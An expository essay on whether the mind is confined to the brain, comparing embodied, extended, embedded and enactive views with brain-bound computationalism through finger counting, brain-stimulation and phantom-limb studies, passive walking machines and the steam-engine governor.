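# Is the mind confined to the brain? Embodied and extended cognition, brain-bound computationalism, and the evidence that could separate them

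## What the disagreement is about

Embodied cognition is a family of views in philosophy and cognitive science that hold that the body, as well as the brain, takes part in thinking. Counting on fingers is one of the simplest examples. To add five to seven, a child says "seven", raises a finger for each number after it, and stops at twelve, when all five fingers of one hand are up. The raised fingers keep the tally, so the child does not have to remember it. The disagreement is about whether the fingers only help the child think, as good light or a quiet room might, or are part of the thinking.

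Wheeler (2013), in *Is Cognition Embedded or Extended?*, asked about the gestures people make as they reason: "are we ever literally thinking with our hands"? Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, used fingers to answer the objection that real cognitive processes are portable ones, which a person can bring to any task anywhere, so that a pocket calculator is only an add-on. Fingers are portable too, and people use them "as working memory in a tricky calculation", so an objector who relies on portability has already accepted that cognition can include part of the body outside the brain. The traditional answer is that fingers are more like a convenient notepad. When a child adds on their fingers, the brain moves the fingers and then reads them, and the adding itself happens in the brain.

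### Two questions that come apart

Arguments about such cases tend to confuse two questions. The first is whether the machinery of thought is wholly in the brain or partly in the rest of the body and the world. The second is whether thinking is computation, meaning rule-governed processing of states that carry information. They are easy to confuse because the tradition that embodied theorists oppose answers them together. *Embodied Cognition*, Lawrence Shapiro and Shannon Spaulding's 2021 entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes that tradition as holding that mental processes are computational and that they take place in the brain because the brain is the computer. A critic of the tradition may be objecting to either claim. The two claims are independent, and each of the four possible combinations of answers has had a serious defender.

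Jerry Fodor, the philosopher best known for the idea that people think in an inner code, or "language of thought", accepted brain-bound computationalism in full. In his 2009 review of Andy Clark's book *Supersizing the Mind* in the London Review of Books, he held that mental events are internal by nature and denied that even sophisticated tools are parts of minds.

Thought can be confined to the brain without being computation. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) imagined sitting in a locked room and following rules written in English for answering strings of Chinese symbols with other strings. The answers might pass for a native speaker's, but Searle would still understand no Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for intentionality, the property mental states have of being about something, whereas certain brain processes are enough. Searle was equally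 firm that the mind is in the brain. Reviewing Searle's 1983 book *Intentionality* in the London Review of Books, Richard Rorty quoted Searle's remark that every person already is a brain in a vat, the vat being the skull.

The opposite combination, in which computation extends beyond the head, follows from ordinary assumptions. Many philosophers had reasoned that if psychology sorts mental states by their computational properties, and a person's computational states depend only on what is physically inside that person, then psychology deals only with what is inside. Wilson (1994), in *Wide Computationalism*, rejected the second premise. Frances Egan had defended it by arguing that two people who match molecule for molecule must also match computationally. Wilson replied that this holds only if the computing system includes nothing outside the person, which is the point at issue. For example,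 someone multiplying large numbers on paper writes down an intermediate result, reads it back and uses it in the next step. These steps follow rules and use symbols that carry information, and some of those symbols are on the page.

Wilson was arguing about things outside the whole person, but the reasoning also applies to fingers. Each raised finger is a stored state, and "put up one more for each number you say" is a rule for changing it. A description of the child's adding as a computation could therefore list the hand among its memory registers. Functionalism holds that a state is mental because of the job it does, not what it is made of. Wheeler (2015), in *The Revolution will not be Optimised*, points out that this doctrine doesn't specify where the job must be done. Wheeler cautions that this shows only that thinking could extend beyond the brain, and that showing it does also requires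 an independent account of what makes something cognitive.

Others reject both halves of the package. The cognitive scientist Michael Spivey, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggested in 2007 that psychologists may be ready to drop the metaphor of the mind as a computer and treat the mind as a continuous natural event made up of brains, bodies and environments. The favourite model for this view is the governor on a steam engine. As the engine speeds up, a spindle spins faster and two weights on it swing outward, which closes the steam valve and slows the engine again. On the usual account, no component calculates the difference between the actual speed and the desired one.

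| | Thinking is computation | Thinking is not computation |
|---|---|---|
| **All the machinery of thought is in the brain** | Fodor: the brain processes symbols in an inner code | Searle: certain brain processes suffice for thought, and running a program never does |
| **Some of the machinery is outside the brain** | Wilson: a computation can run partly through things outside the head | Spivey: the mind is a continuous event in brain, body and environment |

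The table simplifies the right-hand column. Searle's argument shows at most that computing is not enough for thought, so someone could accept it and still believe that brains compute. The nearest current dispute is narrower than Searle's because it concerns consciousness rather than thinking in general. A keynote abstract from ESPP (2026), the conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, contrasts the computational view of consciousness with "biological naturalism", which ties consciousness to living organisms. It cites recent work on biological naturalism by Ned Block and Anil Seth. An organism is more than a brain, so biological naturalism does not by itself settle where the machinery is.

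The most discussed candidates for the bottom right corner are the radical enactivists Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, who hold that the most basic kinds of mind work without representations, meaning inner states that can be accurate or inaccurate about the world. Wheeler doubts that their arguments show that the mind extends beyond the head at all. His own map of the field sorts views by location and representation, while the table sorts them by location and computation. Representation and computation are closely related. If computation requires representation, as many philosophers think, then anyone who gives up representation gives up computation too. But someone can give up computation without giving up representations. Spivey, for example, is quite friendly to them.

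The main point still holds. Showing that the brain computes would not settle whether the fingers are part of thinking, and refuting the computer model would not show that thinking extends beyond the skull. Some on the embodied side saw this early. *The dynamics of what?* (1998), a short commentary on the claim that minds are dynamical systems and not digital computers, put much more weight on the body and environment than on that contrast. It proposed treating cognition as a process embedded in nerves, body and surroundings, a proposal that "would also stand if combined with classic computation".

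### Causes and constituents

If the fingers are part of the thinking, they are a constituent of it and not just a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains the difference with a scone. Baking powder and a hot oven both make the scone rise, but only the baking powder is part of the scone. On the brain-bound view, every part of the machinery of thought lies in the brain, so the fingers are like the oven. Embodied theorists think the fingers are like the baking powder, and they need to give some reason for thinking so.

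Newen and Gallagher (2026), in *4E Cognition*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, use a car instead. A motor is a constituent of a car, while fuel only helps it to run, since a car with an empty tank is still a car. The car and scone examples involve slightly different ideas of a part. Newen and Gallagher define a constituent as something without which the phenomenon could not exist in any possible world. The fingers don't meet that standard, because people can add five to seven without using them. The scone example relies on a weaker idea. A cook can make a flat scone without baking powder, but the baking powder is still part of any scone that contains it. Similarly, the fingers might be part of this child's adding on this occasion, though not of everyone's. The weaker idea is more useful here, and defenders of extended thinking usually need it. Wheeler, for example,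 describes someone who does a calculation with pen and paper on Monday and the same kind of calculation in the head on Thursday.

The parts of a scone are also easier to identify than the parts of thinking, because a scone can be cut open and has a crust that marks where it ends, while thinking is a process with no visible boundary. Philosophers have proposed formal tests for whether something is part of a process, and much of the disagreement depends on these tests.

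Everyone accepts that things outside the brain causally influence cognition, as Newen and Gallagher point out. When the child raises a finger, receptors in the skin, muscles and joints send signals along the nerves to the brain, and light from the hand reaches the eyes. These signals change what the child does next. People also could not think without enough oxygen in the air, but no one concludes that the air is part of the mind. Computationalists can even accept the embodied camp's slogan that cognition "arises from bodily interactions with the world", if it means only that the inputs to cognition often come from such interactions.

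Much of the evidence in this debate is therefore weaker than it looks. Suppose the child puts on mittens and starts making mistakes. An embodied theorist can say that the mittens have disabled part of the adding machinery. A brain-bound theorist can say that the child's brain has lost a useful aid for keeping track, along with the signals that came from it. Both would expect the mistakes. They disagree about whether any of the thinking would be missing if something other than a finger sent the brain exactly the same signals at the right moments. A brain-bound theorist has to say that none would be. Embodied theorists can give different answers, depending on whether they think the finger itself matters or only its role.

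### Four views and a loose word

Researchers usually sort the alternatives to the brain-bound view into four kinds: embodied, extended, embedded and enactive. The embodied view, in its strong form, is that parts of the body outside the brain are parts of some cognitive processes. The extended view is that things outside the body can be parts too, such as the notebook that a man with a failing memory carries everywhere in Clark and Chalmers's best-known example. On this view, a pencilled tally could be part of the process of counting just as a raised finger could.

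The embedded view is a rival to both. Its defenders agree with brain-bound theorists that thinking takes place in the brain, but hold that it relies heavily on the body and surroundings. They point out that people arrange the world so that they have less to work out. In a 2005 experiment by Martin and Schwartz, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, children were better at finding a quarter of eight when they could move pieces of pie than when they could only look at them. An embedded theorist thinks the pieces reduced the mental work, while an extended theorist can interpret the same result as showing that moving the pieces was part of that work.

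Enactivists hold that the mind consists in a living body's self-maintaining interaction with its surroundings, so thinking is an activity of the whole organism rather than a process located somewhere inside it. Some enactivists start from how living things maintain themselves, others from a perceiver's grasp of how sensations change with movement, and radical enactivists from the claim that basic minds do not use representations.

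Writers use these words inconsistently, and "embodied" often covers all four. It also covers a fifth claim, about which areas of the brain carry out thinking, and this use causes the most confusion. Newen and Gallagher call this weak embodiment. A process such as understanding a sentence is weakly embodied if it consists partly of activity in brain areas that typically handle sensation and movement. It is strongly embodied only if it also consists partly of something in the body outside the nervous system, such as posture or movement.

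A large share of the experiments described as embodied cognition bear on the weak claim. When people hear the verbs "kick", "pick" and "lick", for example, the brain areas for the foot, hand and mouth become active. Magnetic stimulation of such areas through the scalp can also affect how well people understand action words. The psychologists Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza have objected that the activity may merely spread to the motor areas from wherever the brain handles the word's meaning, much as thinking of a kick may lead someone to think of moving their leg. This dispute matters to anyone who thinks that concepts are abstract symbols with no trace of the senses in them. But even if the embodied side won it, and silent counting also turned out to depend on the motor area for the hand, a defender of the brain-bound view could accept the findings without giving anything up. The motor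 areas are in the brain, so the findings would only show which parts of the brain handle meaning and arithmetic.

### Where the brain stops

The meaning of "brain-bound" varies somewhat, because writers on both sides draw the boundary in different places. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry places traditional cognition in the brain in one passage and in the nervous system in another. In a third, it gives the embodied claim as the view that cognitive systems include more than "the nervous system and sensory organs". Wheeler draws the orthodox line at the skin, with the head as the typical case. If the boundary were the skin, finger counting would fall inside it and would not challenge the orthodox view.

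The spinal cord and the retina are hard to classify in this debate. The spinal cord is outside the skull, and its circuits can organise reflexes without input from the brain. Anatomists usually draw the brain's boundary so that it excludes the retina, but the retina grows out of the embryonic brain, and its layers of nerve cells start to process an image before any signal enters the optic nerve. Still, a little visual processing in the retina would hardly show that the mind is in the body in any interesting sense.

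The strict boundary is the most useful. It defines the brain as the organ inside the skull and treats the spinal cord and retina as borderline cases. Evidence that the spinal cord did some thinking would refute the brain-bound view as strictly stated. However, its defenders could extend the boundary to the central nervous system with little change to their view, and the finding would not count as strong embodiment by Newen and Gallagher's definition either, since the cord is nervous tissue. But if muscles, joints and skin turned out to be parts of thinking, no small adjustment of the boundary would save the brain-bound view.

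## The case that thinking is computation in the brain

Brain-bound computationalism divides an intelligent act into three stages. The senses convert energy from the world into internal states that carry information, the brain transforms those states, and the muscles carry out the resulting action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, psychologists and linguists have built theories of this form since the 1950s to explain language learning, attention, memory, problem solving and vision.

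Reaching for a mug is a simple example. Suppose the mug is nine centimetres wide and stands 60 centimetres away. Its image on the retina covers an angle of 0.15 radians, or roughly nine degrees. An egg cup half as wide at half the distance would cover the same angle, so the image alone does not determine how far to open the hand. Receptors in the retina convert the light into nerve signals, from which the brain recovers the angle. The brain also estimates the distance, partly from how far the two eyes have turned inward. Width is approximately distance times angle, and 60 times 0.15 is nine. The brain then signals the muscles to open the hand a little wider than nine centimetres. Computationalists regard this arithmetic as an unconscious inference, in which the brain fills in information missing from the image.

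Computationalists disagree about how the brain computes the hand opening. On the classical version, the brain has symbols for the angle and the distance and applies a rule to them. On the connectionist version, simple units excite or inhibit one another through connections of different strengths, and a network of them could come to produce the correct hand opening for each combination of angle and distance without symbols or a stored rule. In *Embodied Cognition and the Extended Mind*, Wheeler counts both versions as orthodox cognitive science and thinks that both have usually given the body a minor role.

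Wheeler illustrates that minor role with someone who solves a whole jigsaw puzzle in their head and then sends their hands a series of movement instructions. If a piece doesn't fit, the failure is just new information for another round of planning. The brain-bound view doesn't require people to do jigsaws this way, and hardly anyone does. Someone who picks up pieces and turns them around repeats the three stages, with each movement changing the next input. So does a child who counts on their fingers. The fact that people move while they think is therefore no objection to the view, but its defenders do need a reason for not counting the hand's movement as part of the thinking.

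### The screening-off argument

The usual reason is an argument with two premises:

1. The body affects thought only by changing the brain.
2. With brain activity held fixed, changing the body changes nothing mental.
3. So the body is a cause of thought and not a part of it.

The term "screening off" comes from the study of causes and probabilities. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but its reading adds nothing if you already know the air pressure, so the pressure is said to screen off the barometer. Brain activity is supposed to screen off the body in the same way.

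Wilson (2013) gives a well-known formulation, from Fodor, of the position this argument supports, which is that cognition supervenes on the intrinsic physical properties of the individual. Two people whose bodies are physically identical must therefore think alike, even in different surroundings. But these properties include those of the whole body, even the fingers, so this formulation doesn't confine cognition to the brain. The brain-bound view requires the stronger claim that two people with the same brain activity must think alike however different the rest of their bodies are. The premise about holding brain activity fixed amounts to this stronger claim.

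The premise that the body affects thought only by changing the brain supports the brain-bound view less than it seems to. An embodied theorist will reject it, because on their view raising a finger changes the child's thinking directly, before any signal reaches the brain. Even if the premise were true, the body could still be part of the machinery of thought, because one part can act through another. The visual areas of the brain affect what a person says only through the areas that control speech, yet everyone counts the visual areas as part of that machinery. A brain-bound theorist can reply that a change in the visual areas alters what the person sees, even when the person says the same words. This is a good reply, but it relies on the other premise, because it depends on what changes mentally when something else stays fixed.

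That premise has different implications depending on whether it concerns a moment or a stretch of time. Suppose the child adding five to seven has reached "ten", has three fingers up, and is relying entirely on the hand to keep the tally. Someone folds one of the fingers down. For a few hundredths of a second, until the signals arrive, the child's brain is the same as if the finger had stayed up. But the child will now stop at thirteen instead of twelve. A brain-bound theorist will say that nothing mental has changed yet and that the child is about to be misled. Someone who thinks of the fingers as a memory store will say that a stored number has just changed from three to two. Anyone who applies the premise to a single moment is assuming that the first description is right. The premise is much more plausible for conscious experience, since it's hard to believe that the child's hand feels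 or looks any different to them before a signal has reached the brain. The philosopher Ned Block has defended the claim that the brain is enough for conscious experience.

But adding takes several seconds, and brain activity stays the same for that long only if every signal from the hand still arrives on time. If the finger is gone, something else has to send its signals. A recording would work only while the brain issues exactly the commands it issued when the recording was made. If the child hesitates before "eleven", the recorded signals will be those of a finger that is already up. A device could instead read the brain's commands and compute the signals a real finger would have sent back. This could keep the brain activity the same, but the device would then be doing the finger's job. People who think the finger's role matters, rather than its flesh, would say the device had replaced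 the finger as a part of the thinking. The argument would still count against anyone who thinks the flesh itself matters, because they would have to say the thinking had lost a part without any difference in the brain or in what the child says. The brain in a vat is the same thought experiment applied to the whole body.

The evidence is indirect, because no one has held a whole brain's activity fixed while changing the body. It comes from cases in which brain activity seems to produce the experience of a bodily event, or the intention to cause one, when the event doesn't happen.

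### Intentions and movements from an electrode

Surgeons sometimes keep patients awake during brain operations to test which areas are safe to cut, which lets researchers ask what a patient feels when a current passes through a particular spot. Desmurget, Reilly and colleagues (2009) did this with seven patients in *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans*. When they stimulated the lower part of the right parietal lobe, towards the back of the brain, patients felt a strong desire to move the left hand, arm or foot. Stimulation on the left side made patients want to move their lips and talk. According to National Geographic's *Electrical stimulation produces feelings of free will*, the patients used words such as "will" and "desire" without prompting, and one said he wanted to lick his lips.

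When Desmurget's team increased the current in these areas, patients believed they had made the movements, although electrodes recorded no muscle activity. Stimulating the premotor cortex, an area further forward that helps prepare movements, made the patients' mouths and limbs move, but they firmly denied having moved.

These results fit the brain-bound view well, since a real movement was neither necessary nor sufficient for the belief that one had happened. But there were few patients, and they were ill. In *Illusory Sensation of Movement Induced by Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation*, Christensen, Lundbye-Jensen and colleagues (2010) suggested that tumours, or possibly sedatives, might explain the surprising denials, and mentioned only four patients with parietal stimulation. *The biophysical bases of will-less behaviors* points out that the stronger current probably also activated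 areas connected to the parietal lobe, so the experiment does not show that this region alone is enough to produce the belief. Nor did anyone test whether the patients could tell an intention produced by the electrode from one of their own, which *Free will debates* considers a crucial omission.

Another gap in this evidence is that the patients' limbs were still sending signals to their brains, even though their muscles did not move. Christensen and colleagues dealt with this by blocking the nerves of healthy volunteers. In ten people, they inflated a cuff around the upper arm for about half an hour, until the person could no longer feel or move the hand. In another experiment, they used a spinal anaesthetic on the legs and analysed the six people whose block was complete enough. They then stimulated the brain through the scalp with half-second bursts of magnetic pulses. The volunteers kept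 their eyes closed and rated any feeling of movement from 0 to 5, where 5 was the strong sensation they had felt during a test before the block.

Volunteers still felt the blocked hand or ankle move when the pulses were over the premotor cortex or the primary motor cortex, which sends commands to the muscles. In the arm experiment, the block weakened the feeling of movement from primary motor stimulation but did not change the feeling from premotor stimulation. The researchers propose that premotor stimulation produces an internal copy of a movement command, and that people perceive this copy as movement.

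The two studies disagree on what the premotor cortex does, because Desmurget's patients moved without feeling it and Christensen's volunteers felt movement without moving. Their quite different methods may explain this. Both studies still found that people can feel a movement that has not taken place, and the nerve block makes it unlikely that signals from the limb caused the feeling. The weaker effect from the primary motor cortex suggests that such signals do normally contribute to the feeling, as both sides expect. Everyone in both studies had spent a lifetime with working limbs, so the results leave open whether a brain that had never had a body to learn from could produce these experiences.

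### Dreams and phantom limbs

Dreaming is the most familiar case of experience without the matching bodily event. People dream of running while they lie in bed, and during REM sleep, when dreams are most vivid, the brainstem blocks most signals to the muscles. A dream of running could still depend on having run, so the dreams of people born without a limb are more informative.

In *Body representation in dreams of congenital and early-life amputees*, Diers, Schredl and colleagues (2025) analysed survey answers from 182 people in Germany who were born with a limb missing or lost one in early childhood. They looked at how often these people's bodies were intact in the dreams they remembered, and compared the answers with those of people who lost a limb as adults.

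| When the limb was lost | People | Reported some dreams with an intact body |
|---|---|---|
| Before birth, no later surgery on the limb | 50 | 30% |
| Before birth, with later surgery on the limb | 25 | 48% |
| Birth to age 2 | 35 | 31% |
| Age 3 to 4 | 34 | 56% |
| Age 5 to 6 | 38 | 53% |
| Adulthood | 1,533 | 75% |

Fifteen of the 50 people in the top row had dreamed of a complete body they had never had. Diers and colleagues also cite two studies in which people paralysed from birth mostly dreamed of themselves as not disabled. Still, the figures rise with age at amputation, so past experience of a whole body appears to matter. A brain-bound theorist can accept this, because that experience could have shaped the brain that now produces the dreams. The data are also rather weak, because people were recalling their dreams long afterwards, and those in the top row could not say what their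 body had been like in about 70% of their dreams. People might also have seen an "intact body" in a dream, perhaps based on other people's bodies, rather than felt one.

Phantom limbs are a similar case in waking life. About 80% of amputees at some point feel that the missing limb is still there, according to a review of 15 studies cited in *Altered bodily perceptions in chronic neuropathic pain conditions and implications for treatment*. The brain's map of the lost limb also seems to last. In *Phantom limb study rewires our understanding of the brain* (2025), the US National Institutes of Health reported brain scans of people before and after the amputation of a hand. When they tried to move the phantom hand, their brain activity looked the same as before the amputation, even a year and a half later.

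A phantom limb after amputation does not prove that the brain produces it alone, because the cut nerves in the stump may still send impulses. However, Scientific American's *Phantom Limbs* notes that people can also have phantoms under spinal anaesthesia. Memory of the limb could also produce the phantom. Neither explanation applies to people born without the limb, who have no severed nerves and nothing to remember. Funk, Brugger and Shiffrar (2005) estimate that 10 to 20% of people born without limbs have phantoms, and these are almost never painful.

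Some researchers conclude that the brain contains an inborn model of a complete body. A case described in *The Psychologist* seems to support them. The patient, R.N., was born with a malformed hand, and after surgeons amputated it, she felt a phantom hand with fingers she had never had. But *Mapping the Invisible Hand* (Longo, Long and Haggard, 2012) mentions another possibility, that people with congenital phantoms have generalised from seeing other people's bodies.

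Reilly and Sirigu (2011), in *Motor Cortex Representation of the Upper-Limb in Individuals Born without a Hand*, favour an explanation based on vision for phantom limbs in people born without a limb. They cite two surveys in which 18% and 8% of such people reported a phantom, and ask why an inborn model would produce no phantom in the rest. They applied magnetic pulses to the motor cortex of four women who were born without a hand and had never felt a phantom. Such pulses can make an amputee's phantom hand move, but in these women they made the stump muscles twitch without producing any feeling of a hand. Because none of the four had phantoms, the experiment cannot show where other people's phantoms come from. However, three other people born without a limb first felt a phantom as adults, after an injury or minor surgery.

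The brain-bound view does not depend much on which explanation is right, because on either one people can feel a hand they never had. If the visual explanation is correct, the eyes contributed only by supplying information that the brain later used.

This is good evidence that experiences of the body do not need the matching body part at the time. It is less relevant to the role of fingers in arithmetic, because vividly feeling a hand does not add numbers. Also, showing that the brain can produce something alone once does not show that it always does so.

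### The embedded alternative

Robert Rupert defends the orthodox view while allowing that the brain may never work alone. In *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004), he accepts that people rely on their surroundings far more than cognitive scientists used to think, but argues that the embedded view already explains this.

Rupert describes a man who wants to speak to his best friend, the only other person in the room. The man could keep a detailed mental picture of everything around him and search it for something that matches his memory of the friend, but it is much easier to look quickly for signs of life and turn towards whatever is moving. This works only because nobody else is in the room, and a psychologist who ignored the room would credit the man with much more mental processing than he needs. The embedded theorist can accept all this and still hold that the thinking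 happens inside the man. The extended theorist wants to treat the man and parts of the room as a single cognitive system, which is a much larger change to how cognitive scientists work. Rupert argues that if the larger change explains nothing more, researchers should stay with the smaller one.

Defenders of the extended view often reply that no one can understand the man's thinking without understanding the room. Rupert agrees, but denies that this makes the room part of the thinking. To understand Germany's invasion of Poland, a historian has to know about the German economy in the 1920s, but that economy was not part of the invasion. If everything relevant to understanding a process were part of it, there would be either a huge number of short-lived cognitive systems or one enormous one, because everything has some connection to everything else.

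This is a strong reply to anyone who argues directly from dependence to parthood. The appeal to conservatism is weaker, because it applies only when the two views explain the findings equally well, and defenders of the extended view deny that they do. It also bears more on which hypothesis scientists should work with than on where thinking takes place. And Rupert drew the boundary around the whole organism, not the brain, so the man's hands fall inside it. A brain-bound theorist who wants to use the argument against the embodied view has to make it again for the body, and claim that the child's fingers, like the empty room, make the brain's task easier without being part of what performs it.

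Wheeler calls the two versions of the embedded view conservative and radical. On the conservative version, which is the usual one, all the thinking happens in the brain. On the radical version, more often called the embodied view in this debate, parts of the body can also belong to the thinking, but nothing beyond the skin can. On the extended view, even the pieces of a jigsaw can be part of the thinking.

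Wheeler uses studies of gesture to show that the conservative version is difficult to refute by experiment. In a 2001 study by Susan Goldin-Meadow and colleagues, children memorised a list, worked on a mathematical problem and then tried to recall the list. Those who were free to gesture while working on the problem remembered more of the list. Goldin-Meadow explains that gesturing took over some of the work and left the brain with more capacity for the list. Wheeler points out that a smartphone also takes over the work of remembering phone numbers, and that this alone does not make it part of anyone's mind. In a later experiment, children's gestures revealed ways of solving a problem that they could not yet put into words. Wheeler notes that their brains might have found the solution first and the gestures only expressed it.

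These are concessions from an opponent, since Wheeler thinks the extended view can probably be defended in the end. Wheeler treats the embedded view as the default, because most people in the debate already accept that thinking relies on the body and its surroundings, and says the burden of proof is on those who claim more. They need an independent account of what makes something cognitive, which Wheeler calls a mark of the cognitive. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, critics of the extended view, have proposed criteria. The embodied camp's best arguments try to show that the body contributes to thinking in a way that can't be explained as outside help.

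## The case that the body is part of the mind

Embodied theorists make several claims about the body, and evidence for one may not be evidence for another. The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro distinguishes three. Conceptualisation is the claim that a creature's body limits and shapes the concepts it can acquire. Replacement is the claim that cognitive scientists should stop explaining thought in terms of computation and representation. Only the third, constitution, directly contradicts the brain-bound view. It is the claim that the body is part of some cognitive processes and not just a cause of them.

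### Concepts shaped by the body

The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argued for conceptualisation from the way people learn. People often grasp a new idea by comparing it to a familiar one, as when a child is told that an election is a kind of race. Not every concept can come from an earlier one, and Lakoff and Johnson thought that the most basic ones come from moving a human body. For example, people have the concept *up* because they stand upright, and almost everything they do either changes that posture or preserves it. On this view, a spherical creature would lack some human concepts, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this is speculation because there is no such creature to test.

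Some experiments support a milder version of the claim. In 1998, Tucker and Ellis asked people to press a button on their left or right to show whether an object, such as a pan, was upright or upside down. People answered faster when the handle pointed towards the hand they were using, although its direction was irrelevant to the question. In 2017, Edmiston and Lupyan found that visual interference made people worse at answering whether a swan has a beak, but not whether it lays eggs. Perhaps the concept of a pan includes traces of handling pans, and the concept of a swan includes traces of seeing swans. Critics reply that people know many things about pans that are not part of the meaning of "pan", and that how to grip one may be among them.

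Even if the critics are wrong, the body might still not be part of the mind. The philosopher Alvin Goldman thinks that the brain represents the body's states in a special format, and that much of cognition uses this format. These representations are all in the brain. Gallagher, in *Embodied and Enactive Approaches to Cognition*, calls this kind of view "strikingly disembodied" and cites Shapiro's suggestion that the same processes could go on in a brain in a vat. Goldman adds that the vat brain's states would probably not be about the same things, since what they are about depends partly on what they interact with. But this makes the body a source of the brain's concepts rather than part of its thinking.

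The same problem affects an example that Newen and Gallagher give of strong embodiment. Human eyes face forwards, so their fields of view overlap by about 135 degrees, which helps people judge depth. A horse's eyes are on the sides of its head, so their fields of view overlap by only 65 to 80 degrees, but the horse can see almost all the way round. The position of the eyes clearly shapes what each animal perceives, but it could do so simply by determining which signals reach the brain.

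Constitution could also be true without conceptualisation. A child who adds five to seven on their fingers might have the same concept of twelve as a creature with tentacles, and the fingers could still be part of the child's adding.

### Walking without a controller

A more direct argument for constitution starts from cases in which the body does work that people had assigned to a controller. The best-known case is a machine from McGeer (1990), in *Passive Dynamic Walking*. It had stiff legs about half a metre long, curved feet and a hinge at the hip, and it could walk down a gentle ramp with no motor driving the legs and no computer directing them. To stop it falling sideways, McGeer gave it a central leg and an outer pair that moved together as one. Each step went as follows:

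1. The standing leg rolled forwards over its curved foot, carrying the hip with it like the top of an upside-down pendulum.
2. The other leg hung from the hip and swung forwards like an ordinary pendulum. Its shape and weight determined how long this took, so nothing had to time the step.
3. The swinging foot hit the ground in front. The impact used up some energy, and the legs exchanged roles.
4. By then the machine was slightly further down the ramp. The drop had supplied as much energy as the step used, so the next step could begin in the same way.

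On a ramp that fell 2.5 centimetres for every metre, the machine walked at 0.46 metres per second and recovered from small disturbances. By McGeer's calculations, each step removed about 30% of any error in speed, which would leave a sixth of the error after five steps. If one step was too long, the next would be too short by a slightly smaller amount, until the stride was regular again.

Earlier two-legged robots needed much more control. In one, a controller set the joint angles for the end of the next step and then drove the joints towards them. Others followed a planned path throughout the step, repeatedly measuring the joints, comparing them with the plan and calculating how hard to push. A third kind applied a schedule of forces its designers had calculated beforehand, with small corrections. *Essentials of Dynamic Walking; Analysis and Design of Two-Legged Robots* explains why a walker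 can do without most of this. Within a single step a walker is always falling over, because it is unstable in the same way as an upside-down pendulum. But the next foot catches it, so only the whole cycle has to be stable.

Someone had to start the machine by hand, and it would have fallen if they had stood it upright and let go. Small motors lifted its feet clear of the ground, and wasted about fifteen times as much energy as the walking itself used. Human walking is not entirely passive either, since people evidently drive their legs forwards as well as letting them swing. McGeer stood on a ledge, let one leg dangle and timed its swing at about 1.4 seconds. An idealised passive walker with such a leg would take about 0.9 seconds over each step, but McGeer's own steps took only 0.50 to 0.55 seconds.

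Still, the machine shows that a regular, stable gait doesn't have to come from a plan, since the machine has neither a plan nor a controller.

### Whether bodies compute

Roboticists often call this "morphological computation", meaning that a body with the right shape takes over computation from the controller. If the body literally computes, one could argue for constitution by saying that the body does some of the thinking, because thinking is computation. But computing may not be enough for thinking, since few people believe that a pocket calculator thinks. It is also doubtful that the body computes.

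Hoffmann (2025), in *The body is not there to compute*, argues that bodies compute only in a metaphorical sense. The passive walker going down its ramp is "pure physics walking". Nobody designed it to compute, so Hoffmann concludes that it doesn't, unless everything does. But if everything computes, so does a stone rolling down the same ramp, and we learn nothing about minds from the fact that legs compute. On Hoffmann's view, animals evolved nervous systems to compute and bodies to act robustly in the world without wasting energy. A good body makes control easier, but Hoffmann doesn't count this as computation.

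Some artificial bodies come closer to computing. Chandana Paul designed a robot that moves forward only when exactly one of its two inputs is on. One circuit spins its wheel when either input is on, and another lifts the wheel off the ground when both are. The robot's movement therefore computes "exactly one", although neither circuit does so alone. Other researchers have used soft, octopus-like arms as computers. A signal makes the arm wobble in a complicated way that depends on its recent movements, and a simple formula turns measurements of the wobble into the answer. Hoffmann accepts that such devices exist but regards them as demonstrations, not practical technology.

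Hoffmann's test depends on what a thing is for, and the child's fingers do much better on it than the walker's legs because the child raises them to keep a tally. So one can agree with Hoffmann about legs and still think that a computation sometimes runs partly through a hand. The drawback of defending constitution this way is that if the hand counts as part of the thinking because of the computation it carries out, then anything else that carried out the same computation would count too. Shapiro has made this complaint about similar arguments for the extended view. He thinks they succeed only to the extent that bodies don't matter as bodies.

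If the walker does not compute, it is better evidence for replacement than for constitution, because it suggests that some skilled behaviour needs less computation than engineers had assumed. A brain-bound theorist can accept this and say that good legs leave the brain with less thinking to do without being part of the mind.

### The governor and its equations

Other embodied theorists appeal to coupling, which is continuous influence in both directions. In 1995, the philosopher Tim van Gelder suggested that the steam-engine governor might be a better model of the mind than the computer. Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, gives the two equations that describe it:

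θ″ = (nω)² sin θ cos θ − (g/l) sin θ − rθ′

Iω′ = P₁(θ) − P

The first equation is about the governor's arms. The angle between the arms and the spindle is θ, the speed of the engine is ω, and a dash marks a rate of change. So θ′ is how fast the angle is growing, and θ″ is how fast that rate is itself changing. The three terms on the right correspond to three influences on the arms:

- (nω)² sin θ cos θ is the outward fling from the spinning, which increases with the engine's speed. The constant n relates the engine's speed to the spindle's.
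- (g/l) sin θ is the pull of gravity, which brings the arms back down. It depends on the strength of gravity, g, and the length of the arms, l.
- rθ′ is friction, which stops the arms from bobbing up and down for ever.

The second equation describes the engine. P₁(θ) is the turning force from the steam, which falls as the arms rise and close the valve. P is the resistance from the machinery the engine drives. The engine speeds up when P₁ is larger than P and slows down when it is smaller, and I measures how hard it is to change the engine's speed. The equations are coupled because the engine's speed appears in the equation for the arms, and the angle of the arms appears in the equation for the engine.

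Suppose a mill owner connects another loom to a steam engine with a governor. The load rises, so the engine slows down. The governor's arms drop, the valve opens, and more steam comes in until the engine's output matches the load again. Weinberger points out that the engine must settle at a slightly lower speed than before, although most accounts say that the governor keeps the speed constant. If the engine returned to exactly its old speed, the arms would return to their old angle and let in only the old amount of steam, which is too little for the extra loom. The governor therefore matches the supply of steam to the work.

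Van Gelder's view that the governor does this without representing anything is debatable. When the arms are steady, θ′ and θ″ are zero, and the first equation reduces to cos θ = g/(ln²ω²). Each steady angle then corresponds to one speed, and the angle controls the steam. This gives some support to philosophers such as William Bechtel, who think the arms do represent the speed. If they are right, the governor is a weaker argument for replacement than it seems.

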